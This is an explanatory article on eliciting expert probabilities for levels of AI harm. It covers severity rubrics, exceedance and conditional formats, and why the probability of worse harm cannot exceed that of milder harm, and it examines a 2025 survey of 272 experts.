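# Eliciting expert probabilities for levels of harm from AI

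## Asking experts how likely each level of harm is

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking specialists to express what they know, and how unsure they are, as probabilities. Analysts use it when records of past events are too sparse to calculate a rate, as they are for AI catastrophes. For years, researchers who study AI risk mostly asked each expert for one number, the probability of human extinction or something close to it, known in the field as "p(doom)". Increasingly, they instead give experts an ordered list of outcomes, from trivial to catastrophic, and ask for a probability for each.

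### What a single number leaves out

One problem with p(doom) is that "doom" is ambiguous. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter complained that the word could mean an AI takeover, human extinction or the loss of all value in the future, and thought the probabilities of these were "pretty different". Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a group of "skeptics" put it at 0.001. Lohn suspects that loose wording accounts for some of this kind of disagreement.

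A precise definition of catastrophe helps only readers who notice it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and counted more than 1 million deaths as catastrophic. An earlier forecasting tournament had set the threshold at 800 million. Forecasts from tournaments of that sort put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, while the 272 experts gave a probability of at least 10% to 18 of the 24 risks they considered. The two groups of respondents also differed, so the definition explains only part of the gap, but anyone who compared the two sets of numbers as forecasts of the same "catastrophe" would be badly misled.

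Asking only how likely harm is to pass a single threshold also leaves out how severe it might be on either side. An expert who gives catastrophe a 5% chance may expect no harm otherwise, or she may expect thousands of deaths. An official deciding which of two dozen risks gets money first needs to know the difference. Saeri and colleagues rejected asking for only the most likely level of harm because it "collapses experts' uncertainty". Instead, they had each expert divide 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk the expert knew about.

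Their survey was also a Delphi study, meaning the same experts answered anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers showed everyone the group's answers and the reasons for them, and each expert could then revise their own answers. At the end, the organisers pooled the answers into one set of figures by taking the mean.

### Levels, rubrics, thresholds, horizons and scenarios

A severity level is one of several ordered categories of harm. Saeri and colleagues used five: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. These words mean different things to different people, so a survey needs a severity rubric, a table that states what counts as each level. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey with the University of Queensland, has published a rubric. For physical harm, minor means injuries without loss of life, substantial means 1 to 99 casualties,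 severe runs from there up to a million deaths, and catastrophic is anything beyond a million. The column for financial loss runs from under $10,000 to $10 trillion or more, and eight others cover areas such as privacy, the environment and democratic norms. Experts were instructed to go by the highest level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

A threshold is the point where one level ends and the next begins, such as the first death or the millionth. In pilot tests, Saeri and colleagues found that some AI-related risks might already cost more than $10 billion a year, then the floor for catastrophic financial loss, so they raised the floor to $100 billion. Severe loss still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. They accepted this gap because a sixth level would have added work for little gain in precision. They also admit that entries on the same row may not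 be equally bad. The catastrophic row lists "authoritarian lock-in" beside "more than 1 million deaths", though they suggest that 100 million deaths might be a closer match for lock-in.

The horizon is the period the question covers, in this case five years. It has to be explicit, because the chance that something happens by 2050 can't be smaller than the chance that it happens by 2030. The scenario is the state of the world the expert should assume. Each expert in the survey answered once for "business as usual", with no additional AI-specific mitigations, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with sensible and cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, and they concede that experts may have imagined different policies under it.

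### The risk curve

Describing a risk by a whole set of probabilities is a much older idea than AI surveys. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each possible event, with its probability and its damage, makes a triplet, and the risk is the full set of triplets. (They call the events "scenarios". A scenario in their sense is something that might happen, such as a pipe break in a reactor, whereas a scenario in an AI survey is a background assumption.)

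Kaplan and Garrick order events by damage, then add up their probabilities from the worst event to the mildest. The running total at each event is the probability of that much damage or more. Plotted against damage, these totals form a descending staircase, and a smooth line through it is the risk curve. They justify the smoothing by arguing that a category like "pipe break" already covers breaks of many sizes, so the steps only approximate something continuous. Severity levels are similarly broad categories. Engineers still use such curves. *Risk Curve*, a chapter of a TU Delft textbook, describes the most common type, the FN curve, which gives the probability of at least N deaths, often with logarithmic scales on both axes.

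Kaplan and Garrick argued against calling risk "probability times consequence" because multiplying the two equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, which they thought was plainly wrong. They wrote, "A single number is not a big enough concept." Also, when two risk curves cross, neither risk is simply the bigger one.

They added that one curve was not enough either, because people who see a risk curve ask how confident the analyst is in it. Their answer was to draw a family of curves that shows the uncertainty about the curve itself. Lohn raises a related objection to AI risk estimates, and it applies to a spread over five levels as much as to p(doom). He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, 1/3 is a reasonable probability of rolling a star, but the die could have as few as one star or as many as four. In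 the same way, an expert who says 25% may have strong evidence on both sides or next to none. Lohn would have experts state separately how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it won't, and assign the rest to ignorance. Certainties of 0.25 and 0.75 then correspond to a probability of 25%, and so do certainties of 0.001 and 0.003, with 0.996 left for ignorance. Dividing 100 points among severity levels shows how much harm the expert has in mind, but not how much she knows.

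### Four ways to put the question

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the survey's results, comes with a worked example in which the five levels get 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5%. The same beliefs look like this in three of the four question formats:

| Severity level | Category probability | Exceedance probability | Conditional chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 20% | 100% | – |
| Minor | 30% | 80% | 80% |
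| Substantial | 30% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Severe | 15% | 20% | 40% |
| Catastrophic | 5% | 5% | 25% |

**Category probabilities** are an expert's probabilities that the outcome will fall in each level. The outcome can fall in only one level, so the probabilities must add up to 100%. Experts usually give them by dividing 100 points among the levels (the 100-point allocation). *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a physical version in which experts place counters in about ten bins. The question has to be about the worst level that harm reaches, because a world with a catastrophe will also contain plenty of minor harm.

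**Exceedance probabilities.** The expert answers a separate question for each threshold, such as how likely the risk is to cause substantial harm or worse, then severe harm or worse. The answers are points on Kaplan and Garrick's curve. Negligible harm or worse is certain by definition, so five levels require only four questions.

In a **conditional chain**, the expert first says how likely harm is to reach the minor level, then how likely it is to reach the substantial level if it has reached the minor one, and so on up. This method suits very small probabilities. Few people have a feel for 1 in 10,000, but four steps of 1 in 10 multiply to the same probability. The weakness is that each answer affects the probability of every higher level. If our expert had said 90% at the first step and changed nothing else, her probability of catastrophe would have risen from 5% to about 5.6%.

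In the **fixed-probability** format, the researcher names a probability and the expert supplies the level of harm, the reverse of the other formats. For example, the researcher might ask what number of deaths the expert sees a 5% chance of reaching or passing. O'Hagan describes a common form in which the expert first gives a median, a value that the true figure is equally likely to fall above or below, and then divides the range on each side of it into two equally likely parts. The expert only has to judge which ranges are equally likely, without stating a probability.

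Asking an expert for the level of harm at a fixed probability requires a numerical scale, such as deaths or dollars, because no number lies halfway between "election interference" and "systematic voter suppression". Suppose our expert was thinking only of deaths, and that "casualties" in the rubric means deaths. Her answers then give a 50% chance of at least one death, a 20% chance of at least 100 and a 5% chance of more than a million. If the researcher fixes the probability at 20%, she should answer 100 deaths. At 10%, her category probabilities imply only that her answer should lie between 100 and a million. Her 80% for "minor or worse" cannot be converted into a number of deaths, because negligible and minor harm both mean zero deaths.

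### Converting between the formats

Number the levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Write pₖ for the category probability of level k, Eₖ for the exceedance probability and cₖ for the link in the chain that leads up to level k. Then:

- Eₖ = pₖ + pₖ₊₁ + … + p₅
- pₖ = Eₖ − Eₖ₊₁, with p₅ = E₅
- cₖ = Eₖ ÷ Eₖ₋₁
- Eₖ = c₂ × c₃ × … × cₖ

The probability of substantial harm or worse is 30 + 15 + 5 = 50%. Subtracting the 20% for severe harm or worse gives back the 30% for exactly substantial harm. The third link of the chain, the probability of severe harm or worse given at least substantial harm, is 20 ÷ 50 = 40%. Multiplying all four links (0.8 × 0.625 × 0.4 × 0.25) gives back the 5% for catastrophe.

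Some answers can't be converted from one format to another. If an expert answers threshold by threshold and gives 3% to severe harm or worse but 5% to catastrophe, subtracting gives severe harm a category probability of −2%, which is impossible. Her answers break the monotonicity constraint, the rule that exceedance probabilities cannot rise as severity rises. Category probabilities of zero or more that add up to 100% can't produce this error, and neither can a chain whose links all lie between 0 and 100%. But if an expert using the chain gives no chance to severe harm or worse, the next link would be zero divided by zero, so the next question has no answer.

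Analysts get the same exceedance probabilities whether they average across experts before or after converting from category probabilities, but the order changes the result for a chain of conditional probabilities. Suppose one expert gives 20% to severe or worse harm and 5% to catastrophic harm, and a second gives 2% and 1%. Their probabilities of catastrophic harm given severe or worse harm are 25% and 50%, which average 37.5%. But their averaged exceedance probabilities are 11% and 3%, which imply a conditional probability of about 27%. An analyst who publishes a chain for a whole panel has to say which method was used.

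### The mean severity score

Two dozen distributions are hard to rank, so researchers often reduce each one to a mean severity score. They number the levels from 1 to 5, multiply each number by its level's probability and add the results. In the example, the products from negligible to catastrophic are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which sum to 2.55. Adding the five exceedance probabilities (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05) gives the same score, so every threshold counts equally. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of exceeding negligible harm raises the score as much as adding ten to the chance of catastrophe.

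That is a strong assumption when the levels run from scratches to a million deaths. An expert who put 45% on minor harm and 55% on substantial harm would also score 2.55, with no chance of catastrophe. A second risk with category probabilities of 50, 10, 10, 10 and 20% scores 2.40 and ranks below the first, although it is four times as likely to end in catastrophe. Its risk curve starts lower than the first risk's curve and ends higher, which is the crossing that Kaplan and Garrick had in mind. They accepted that an analyst could reduce a curve to one number by weighting each amount of damage, but "at the cost of a great loss of information".

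The five categories also don't provide enough information to calculate an expected number of deaths. In the example, the 15% for severe harm could contribute anywhere from 15 to 150,000 expected deaths, depending on what toll between 100 and a million the expert had in mind.

In the survey, risks with the same mean severity had different estimated chances of catastrophe. Three risks tied for the highest mean severity under business as usual, at 3.49: AI with dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics (races between developers or states). Experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%, and competitive dynamics 16.6%. Power centralisation had a slightly lower mean, 3.47, but a higher chance of catastrophe, 18.0%, than competitive dynamics. The 95% confidence intervals around these figures are wide and overlap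 (16.9 to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, 12.0 to 21.6% for competitive dynamics), so the order of the four risks is uncertain on either measure.

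## Why the probability of worse harm can never be higher

Probabilities of 3% for severe harm or worse and 5% for catastrophe are inconsistent, whatever one believes about AI. Every catastrophe counts as severe harm or worse, so catastrophe can't be the more probable of the two. The same holds on any numerical scale, since an outcome with at least 1,000 deaths also has at least 100.

### The proof from nested events

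Suppose the question is about deaths from some AI risk over five years. Split "at least 100 deaths" into two cases that can't both happen, "100 to 999 deaths" and "at least 1,000 deaths". Probabilities of events that exclude each other add up, so

P(at least 100) = P(100 to 999) + P(at least 1,000)

P(at least 100) is the sum of P(100 to 999) and P(at least 1,000). P(100 to 999) can't be negative, so P(at least 100) can't be smaller than P(at least 1,000). The two are equal only if the expert is sure that the toll won't be between 100 and 999. The same reasoning applies at every threshold, so the probability can never rise as the level of harm increases.

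The exceedance probability for a level of harm is the probability of harm at least that bad. When an expert divides 100 points among the levels, it is the sum of the points on that level and all worse levels. Points can't be negative, so the exceedance probability can't rise as harm gets worse.

The converse also holds. If exceedance probabilities begin at 100%, never rise and never go below zero, then subtracting each from the one before, and keeping the last as the probability of the worst category, gives category probabilities that are zero or more and add up to 100%. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) defines a set of beliefs as coherent if some probability distribution matches every one of them, and the subtraction produces such a distribution. So for one risk, one horizon and one scenario, coherence requires only that the exceedance probabilities satisfy the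 monotonicity constraint.

A 100-point allocation prevents incoherent answers only within a single question. An expert could give catastrophe 5% in an allocation for the next five years and 3% in one for the next ten. Each allocation would add up to 100, but the two would be incoherent together, because any catastrophe in the next five years also falls within the next ten.

### The betting argument

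These numbers are rough, so why should a reversal of a few points matter? Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, answered by treating a degree of belief as a price for a bet. In the simplest case, from the philosopher Hájek, his credence in heads is ½, so he values a bet that pays $1 on heads at 50 cents.

Suppose an expert says 10% for at least 100 deaths and 15% for at least 1,000. A ticket that pays $100 if at least 100 people die is then worth $10 to her, and a ticket that pays $100 if at least 1,000 die is worth $15. If a bookmaker buys the first ticket from her for $10 and sells her the second for $15, she loses money whatever the death toll. If fewer than 100 people die, neither ticket pays and she loses $5. If between 100 and 999 die, she owes $100 on the ticket she sold and loses $105. If at least 1,000 die, she collects $100 and pays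 out $100, so she loses $5.

Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets whose prices guarantee a net loss. People whose probabilities add up to too much are also vulnerable to one. In an example from *Dutch Book Arguments* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who is 51% sure of a statement and 51% sure of its negation pays $1.02 for two bets that together return $1.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ramsey mentioned the threat of a Dutch book only in passing, and philosophers have argued ever since about what he meant to show and whether a sound version of the argument exists. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* describes several reasons why the price you would pay for a bet might not match your confidence. You might be confident of something but not pay much to bet on it, because buying the bet would make it false. Or you might consider all your transactions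 together and refuse the one that would guarantee a loss. An expert might also pay less for a bet on an AI catastrophe because she doubts that anyone would be around to pay her if she won.

Most of these worries matter less for the monotonicity constraint, because it needs only one comparison. A ticket on at least 100 deaths pays whenever a ticket on at least 1,000 deaths pays, and sometimes when it doesn't. An expert who values the 1,000-death ticket at $15 and the 100-death ticket at $10 is making a mistake, even if she never trades, because she puts a higher value on the ticket that pays in fewer cases.

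People do make this mistake. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave 59 people a hypothetical choice of sequences to bet on, using a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same with a green added, so it couldn't come up unless the shorter one did. But 63% preferred the longer sequence, apparently because its share of greens was closer to what the die should produce. When the researchers showed 88 Stanford students a similar pair, with an argument written out for each side, 76% chose the argument that the shorter sequence wins whenever the longer one does.

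### The accuracy argument

De Finetti also had an argument that involves no money. Each probability gets a penalty equal to the square of the difference between it and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalties for the two questions are then added. The table compares the expert's total with the total for a replacement that gives 12.5% to both questions, in each of the three possible worlds.

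| Deaths | Expert (10% and 15%) | Replacement (12.5% and 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.10² + 0.15² = 0.0325 | 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.03125 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.90² + 0.15² = 0.8325 | 0.875² + 0.125² = 0.78125 |
| At least 1,000 | 0.90² + 0.85² = 1.5325 | 0.875² + 0.875² = 1.53125 |

The replacement has the lower penalty in every row. The expert can therefore know, before anything happens, that her own answers will score worse.

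The expert's two probabilities can be drawn as a point, with the probability of at least 100 deaths on the horizontal axis and the probability of at least 1,000 on the vertical axis. The three worlds are then the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the penalty is the squared distance from the expert's point to the point for the world that occurs. Coherent answers fill the triangle with those three points as its corners. The expert's point, (0.10, 0.15), lies just outside the triangle, and the nearest point on its edge is (0.125, 0.125). Moving from outside a triangle to its nearest point reduces the distance to every corner. Each penalty falls by at least the squared length of the move, 0.025² + 0.025² = 0.00125, which is exactly the gain in the first and third rows.

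De Finetti worked with squared error. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that for any proper scoring rule and any incoherent set of answers, there is a coherent set with a lower penalty in every possible world. A scoring rule is proper if an expert who wants the lowest expected penalty does best by stating what she really believes. In their example, someone who believes 60% expects a squared-error penalty of 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.2425 if she says 65%. Absolute error isn't proper, and under it saying 65% would cut her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. In the worked example with three worlds, answering 12.5% to both questions still gives a lower penalty than the incoherent answers in every world under a logarithmic rule, which is proper. Under absolute error, it only ties with them in the first and third worlds.

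*Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that the betting and penalty arguments rule out exactly the same answers. The penalty argument is more useful for a survey because it is about the accuracy of the numbers, which matters whether or not the experts gamble.

Averaging two reversed answers always improves the score by at least half the squared gap between them, which is only 0.0002 for 3% and 5%. If the harm lands between the two thresholds, the improvement is about as large as the gap itself. Some other corrections can make the score worse. With original answers of 10% and 15%, changing both to 10% would score worse if at least 1,000 people died (1.62 against 1.5325), and changing both to 15% would score worse if fewer than 100 did (0.045 against 0.0325).

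### The same rule for horizons, causes and scenarios

The proof works whenever one event includes another, and surveys of AI risk contain several such pairs besides levels of harm.

Time horizons are one example, because the probability of a harm can't fall as the period gets longer. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives forecasts of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If an expert believes the danger will peak in the 2030s and then fade, her cumulative probability should level off, not drop.

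Harm that AI causes can't be more likely than the same harm from any cause. The institute's median expert followed this rule, putting an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and a catastrophe from any cause at 15%, assuming rapid AI progress. People can find the rule hard to follow when the narrower event comes with a story. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked half of a group of 245 students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked the other half how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood that year. The geometric mean of the answers was 2.2% for the flood from any cause and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake. Professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul made the same kind of error. One group gave 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the US and the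 Soviet Union, while another gave 0.47% to the same suspension plus a Russian invasion of Poland.

Something similar may have happened in the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which went to researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In one group, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median was 5%. Another 661 respondents estimated the probability of a narrower event, that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The 2022 survey had produced the same two medians. No respondent saw both questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but similar groups of researchers should not find the narrower event more likely. The size of the effect is uncertain because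 the means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%, and a median can easily jump between popular round answers like 5% and 10%.

People rank probabilities much more reliably when the outcomes are thresholds on one plain scale. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 Stanford students to rank possible results for a runner by likelihood, nobody ranked a mile under 4 minutes above a mile under 4:06. Yet 76% ranked a combined result, a fast second half and a mile under 4 minutes, above one of its two parts. That suggests experts will rarely give a higher death count a higher probability when they see plain counts side by side. Levels with vivid descriptions, such as "authoritarian lock-in", may be more prone to this error, though that is a guess from experiments on other subjects.

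Inclusion also sets a minimum for the chance that at least one of the 24 risks turns catastrophic, which Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts to estimate. They warn against inferring from their results that this chance is high, because catastrophes are probably correlated. Still, it can't be lower than the chance for any single risk, such as the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities under business as usual. Different experts rated different risks, so this minimum applies to the panel's pooled figures, not to any one expert's beliefs.

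Scenarios add a slightly different constraint. If two scenarios cover every possibility and don't overlap, the unconditional probability must lie between the two conditional ones, because it is their average weighted by the probability of each scenario. Suppose an expert thinks progress must be either slow or rapid, and gives catastrophe a 2% probability under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. She can't consistently give 12% overall. If she says 4%, she has implied a 25% chance of rapid progress, because 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. If the survey also asks how likely rapid progress is, researchers can check whether her four answers are consistent.

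An expert's overall probability of harm has to lie between her probabilities under each scenario only if the scenarios cover every possibility, and often they don't. In the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in its rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, which leaves out many possibilities in between. The two scenarios in the survey of 272 experts, business as usual and pragmatic mitigations, leave out an emergency programme to halt dangerous AI and a world in which governments drop existing protections. An expert could therefore coherently give an overall probability above or below both of her scenario probabilities. She could even give a higher probability of harm under pragmatic mitigations than under business as usual, if she thinks regulation would backfire.

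### When a higher number for worse harm is no mistake

When each level of harm is a separate category, a worse level can have a higher probability. An expert may well give catastrophe 20% and severe harm short of catastrophe 10%. If a survey asks for the chance of "severe harm", some experts will include catastrophes and others won't. Asking for the chance of "severe harm or worse" makes clear that catastrophes count.

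Gaps between levels cause a less obvious problem. The rubric that Saeri and colleagues used has no level for a loss of $50 billion. Adding the points for severe and catastrophic harm therefore doesn't give the probability of losing at least $100 million, because it omits losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, unless the expert has counted them in a neighbouring level. The rubric's levels may also overlap. If the "casualties" that define substantial harm include the injured, an accident that hurts 50 people and kills nobody counts as both minor and substantial. A rule to use the highest level that applies can resolve an overlap, but losses that fall in a gap would still have no level.

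Even when a rubric covers several kinds of harm, a worse level can't be more probable than a milder one, because "severe or worse" means reaching at least the severe row in one or more columns. The rule doesn't apply when comparing the rubric with a question about deaths alone. Because authoritarian lock-in counts as catastrophic, an expert could coherently give power centralisation an 18% chance of catastrophe and only a 5% chance of killing at least 100 people.

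When a question joins two thresholds with "or", raising one and lowering the other could make the probability rise or fall. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI-driven event was, by the end of 2050, to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median expert said 62%. If an imaginary question asked about 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, neither event would include the other. A crash that kills 60 people would count only for the institute's question, and a $20 billion blackout that kills nobody would count only for the imaginary one.

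Insurers keep separate exceedance curves for single events and for yearly totals. The occurrence curve gives the probability that the largest event in a year exceeds some loss, and the aggregate curve gives the probability that the year's total does. In a small example from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2017), four years have total losses of 100, 0, 800 and 100, and the 800 comes from two events of 500 and 300. Based on those four years, there is a one in four chance of a total above 600 and no chance of a single event above 500. On each curve, the probability never rises as the loss gets larger, but a point on one curve gives little information about a point on the other.

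The distinction between total harm and harm from a single event matters for AI because much of the damage could come in small pieces. Assuming slow AI progress, the institute's median expert expects the FBI to receive reports of $25 billion in cybercrime losses in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Those three years alone add up to $106 billion, which would not require any one enormous attack. Someone could therefore reasonably think that a total of $100 billion over the period is more likely than one event that costs $10 billion.

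Adding category probabilities also gives too high a total when more than one event can happen in the same period. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) gives an example in which the yearly probabilities of hurricanes from Category 5 down to Category 1 are 0.3, 0.6, 1.1, 3 and 4%. They add up to 9%, but the chance of at least one hurricane is only 8.73%, because some years would have two or more. The correct figure is 1 minus the product of the chances that each kind doesn't strike (0.997 × 0.994 × 0.989 × 0.97 × 0.96). Asking about the worst level of harm reached avoids this problem.

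Two answers can be inconsistent only if they also share a scenario and a starting date. The institute's median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 5% probability by 2050 under rapid progress and 2% by 2100 under slow progress. These answers are consistent, even though the shorter horizon has the higher probability, because the scenarios differ. A question about "the next five years" covers different years each time a survey repeats it, so its answer may fall from one edition to the next.

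If the same people answer both questions and none of them gives the worse harm a higher probability, the panel's mean and median won't be higher for the worse harm either. So if the panel's mean or median is higher for the worse harm, at least one member gave it a higher probability or different people answered the two questions.

### Coherent and wrong

Giving coherent answers requires no knowledge of the subject. One expert could give a probability of 90% to at least 100 deaths and 80% to at least 1,000, another could give 0.1% and 0.01%, and both would be coherent. Predd and colleagues also proved that no coherent set of answers scores better than a different coherent set in every possible world, so the argument that ruled out 10% and 15% can't be used to choose between these two experts.

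A coherent answer can still get a larger penalty than an incoherent one. If fewer than 100 people die, the expert who said 90% and 80% gets a penalty of 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45, while the incoherent expert gets 0.0325.

There is good reason to expect large errors in this field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that respondents gave very different answers to many of its questions, so only some of them can be close to the truth. It also cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. Everyone in that experiment could still have been coherent. Saeri and colleagues say that their own figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".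 If figures are calibrated, events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check that against.

A more basic objection is that experts have no exact probabilities. An expert may feel only that the chance of 1,000 deaths is low, perhaps between 2% and 10%, so any single number she writes down is partly invented. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is still the only logical way to represent uncertainty, but they accept that there are limits to what researchers can realistically elicit from experts.

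The monotonicity constraint holds however that dispute is settled, because it concerns order and not exact values. Tversky and Kahneman called the closely related conjunction rule, that two things together can't be likelier than either one alone, a "qualitative law" of probability. Suppose the expert finds a set of distributions plausible. In each of them, at least 100 deaths is no less likely than at least 1,000, so the bottom and top of her range for 100 can't be lower than the bottom and top of her range for 1,000. The ranges can still overlap. For example, she might say 5 to 20% for at least 100 deaths and 2 to 10% for at least 1,000.

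The overlap also explains how a sensible expert could give reversed answers. If the two questions are on separate pages, she might pick 6% for at least 100 deaths and 9% for at least 1,000. The bookmaker would still struggle to exploit her. Hájek assumes that a person buys and sells a bet at the same price, but a cautious expert with these ranges would pay no more than $2 for the ticket on 1,000 deaths and ask at least $20 for the ticket on 100. Her beliefs are consistent despite the two numbers she picked, and changing both to 8% would remove the reversal while keeping each answer within its range.

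## A 2025 survey that spread 100 points over five levels of harm

The 100-point format that Saeri and colleagues chose rules out incoherent answers to any one question, but two experts who enter the same numbers may still mean different things. The team published a sample of the experts' written comments, which show that some experts understood the question differently.

### Who answered, and about what

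Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI lab, a government AI agency or a policy think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the 272 respondents came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Nearly half of those who described their employer worked at universities, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. Many respondents are also co-authors of the paper.

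The 24 risks, which range from exposure to toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals, come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varies widely. Lack of transparency had 163, dangerous capabilities 120, weapons and cyberattacks 84, and environmental harm 34.

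A specialist in AI-enabled weapons knows more about them than a generalist does, but may have chosen the subject because it frightened her. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. There is a little evidence that specialists don't always rate their own subject as worse than outsiders do. Each of the 272 experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list. Overreliance on AI came eighth in that vote, but only 20th when people who claimed expertise in it rated its severity.

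The first round went out in September 2025, so the five years end in September 2030. The team thought a three-year horizon would tie experts too closely to current systems, while ten or fifteen years would add a lot of uncertainty without making the answers more useful.

The researchers kept the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario vague because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor experts on a number with no clear meaning. Pilot testers took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures, but the measures experts imagined in the survey itself varied widely. One expert, writing about dangerous capabilities, listed controls on computing power and mandatory tests before release. Another, writing about AI with its own goals, expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress. An expert on cyberattacks thought the pragmatic course was for every side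 to have the same capabilities, balancing each other out. One respondent objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody economises on nuclear safety.

### The rubric's ten kinds of harm

The rubric has ten columns, one for each kind of harm, and five rows. These are its bottom, middle and top rows, in shortened form:

| Kind of harm | Negligible (at most) | Substantial | Catastrophic |
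|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Minor injuries | 1 to 99 casualties | Over 1 million deaths |
| Infrastructure | Brief local disruption | Regional disruption or failure of a critical service | Collapse across a continent or the world |
| Property damage | $10,000 | $1 million to $100 million | $100 billion or more |
| Financial loss | $10,000 | $1 million to $100 million | $100 billion or more |
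| Environment | Minor, reversible damage | Long-term or ecosystem-wide damage | Devastation of a continent or worse |
| Toxic content | Moderately offensive material | Harassment or incitement affecting thousands | Breakdown of society or of shared truth |
| Differential treatment | Noticeable bias | Widespread discrimination | Systemic oppression worldwide |
| Human and civil rights | Limited restrictions | Widespread violations affecting thousands | Complete abolition of rights |
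| Democratic norms | Minor violations | Systematic voter suppression | Global democratic collapse |
| Privacy | Contained breach of basic data | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Total surveillance state |

A future counts as catastrophic if it reaches the catastrophic level in any one column, so the probability of catastrophe can be much higher than the probability of any particular catastrophe. Suppose an expert gives a 2% chance to catastrophic harm in each of six columns. If she thinks the six are independent, she should enter 11 points for catastrophe, because 1 − 0.98⁶ is about 0.11. If she thinks all six would happen together or not at all, she should enter 2. Deaths are only one of the ten columns, so a 10% chance of catastrophe can include futures in which far fewer than a million people die.

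Saeri and colleagues adapted the rubric from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and from scales by Simon Mylius, a co-author of the paper. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a five-level scale of similar origin to grade AI incidents. Low thresholds suit the tracker because a $10,000 loss from a single incident is worth recording. The survey, however, asked about all the harm a risk might cause worldwide over five years, and almost any risk will cost somebody $10,000 in that time.

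Several experts noticed that the lowest levels covered very little harm. One pointed out that a single lawyer who files a brief full of invented citations could easily cause $10,000 of damage, so negligible and even minor harm were hard to imagine. Another calculated that the harm would be substantial if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year each lost a year's work. Experts who reason this way have little use for the bottom two levels and mostly divide their points among the other three. That could push up the figures for catastrophe if people tend to put some points on every level, which is known as partition dependence. For example, an expert who had no idea and split her points evenly over all five levels would give catastrophe 20%.

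### What an expert should enter

The question was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk over the next five years. Taken literally, it calls for five separate probabilities. These need not add up to 100, because fraud at the minor level and fraud at the catastrophic level can both occur in the same five years.

An expert might be certain that AI-enabled fraud will cause at least minor harm, and give a 70% chance to substantial harm or worse, 40% to severe harm or worse and 20% to catastrophe. If she entered these probabilities as points, her answers for the five levels would add up to 330, but she has only 100 to allocate.

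| Severity level | Chance that harm of this level occurs | Points she should enter | Literal answers shrunk to fit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 100% | 0 | 30 |
| Minor | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| Substantial | 70% | 30 | 21 |
| Severe | 40% | 20 | 12 |
| Catastrophic | 20% | 20 | 6 |

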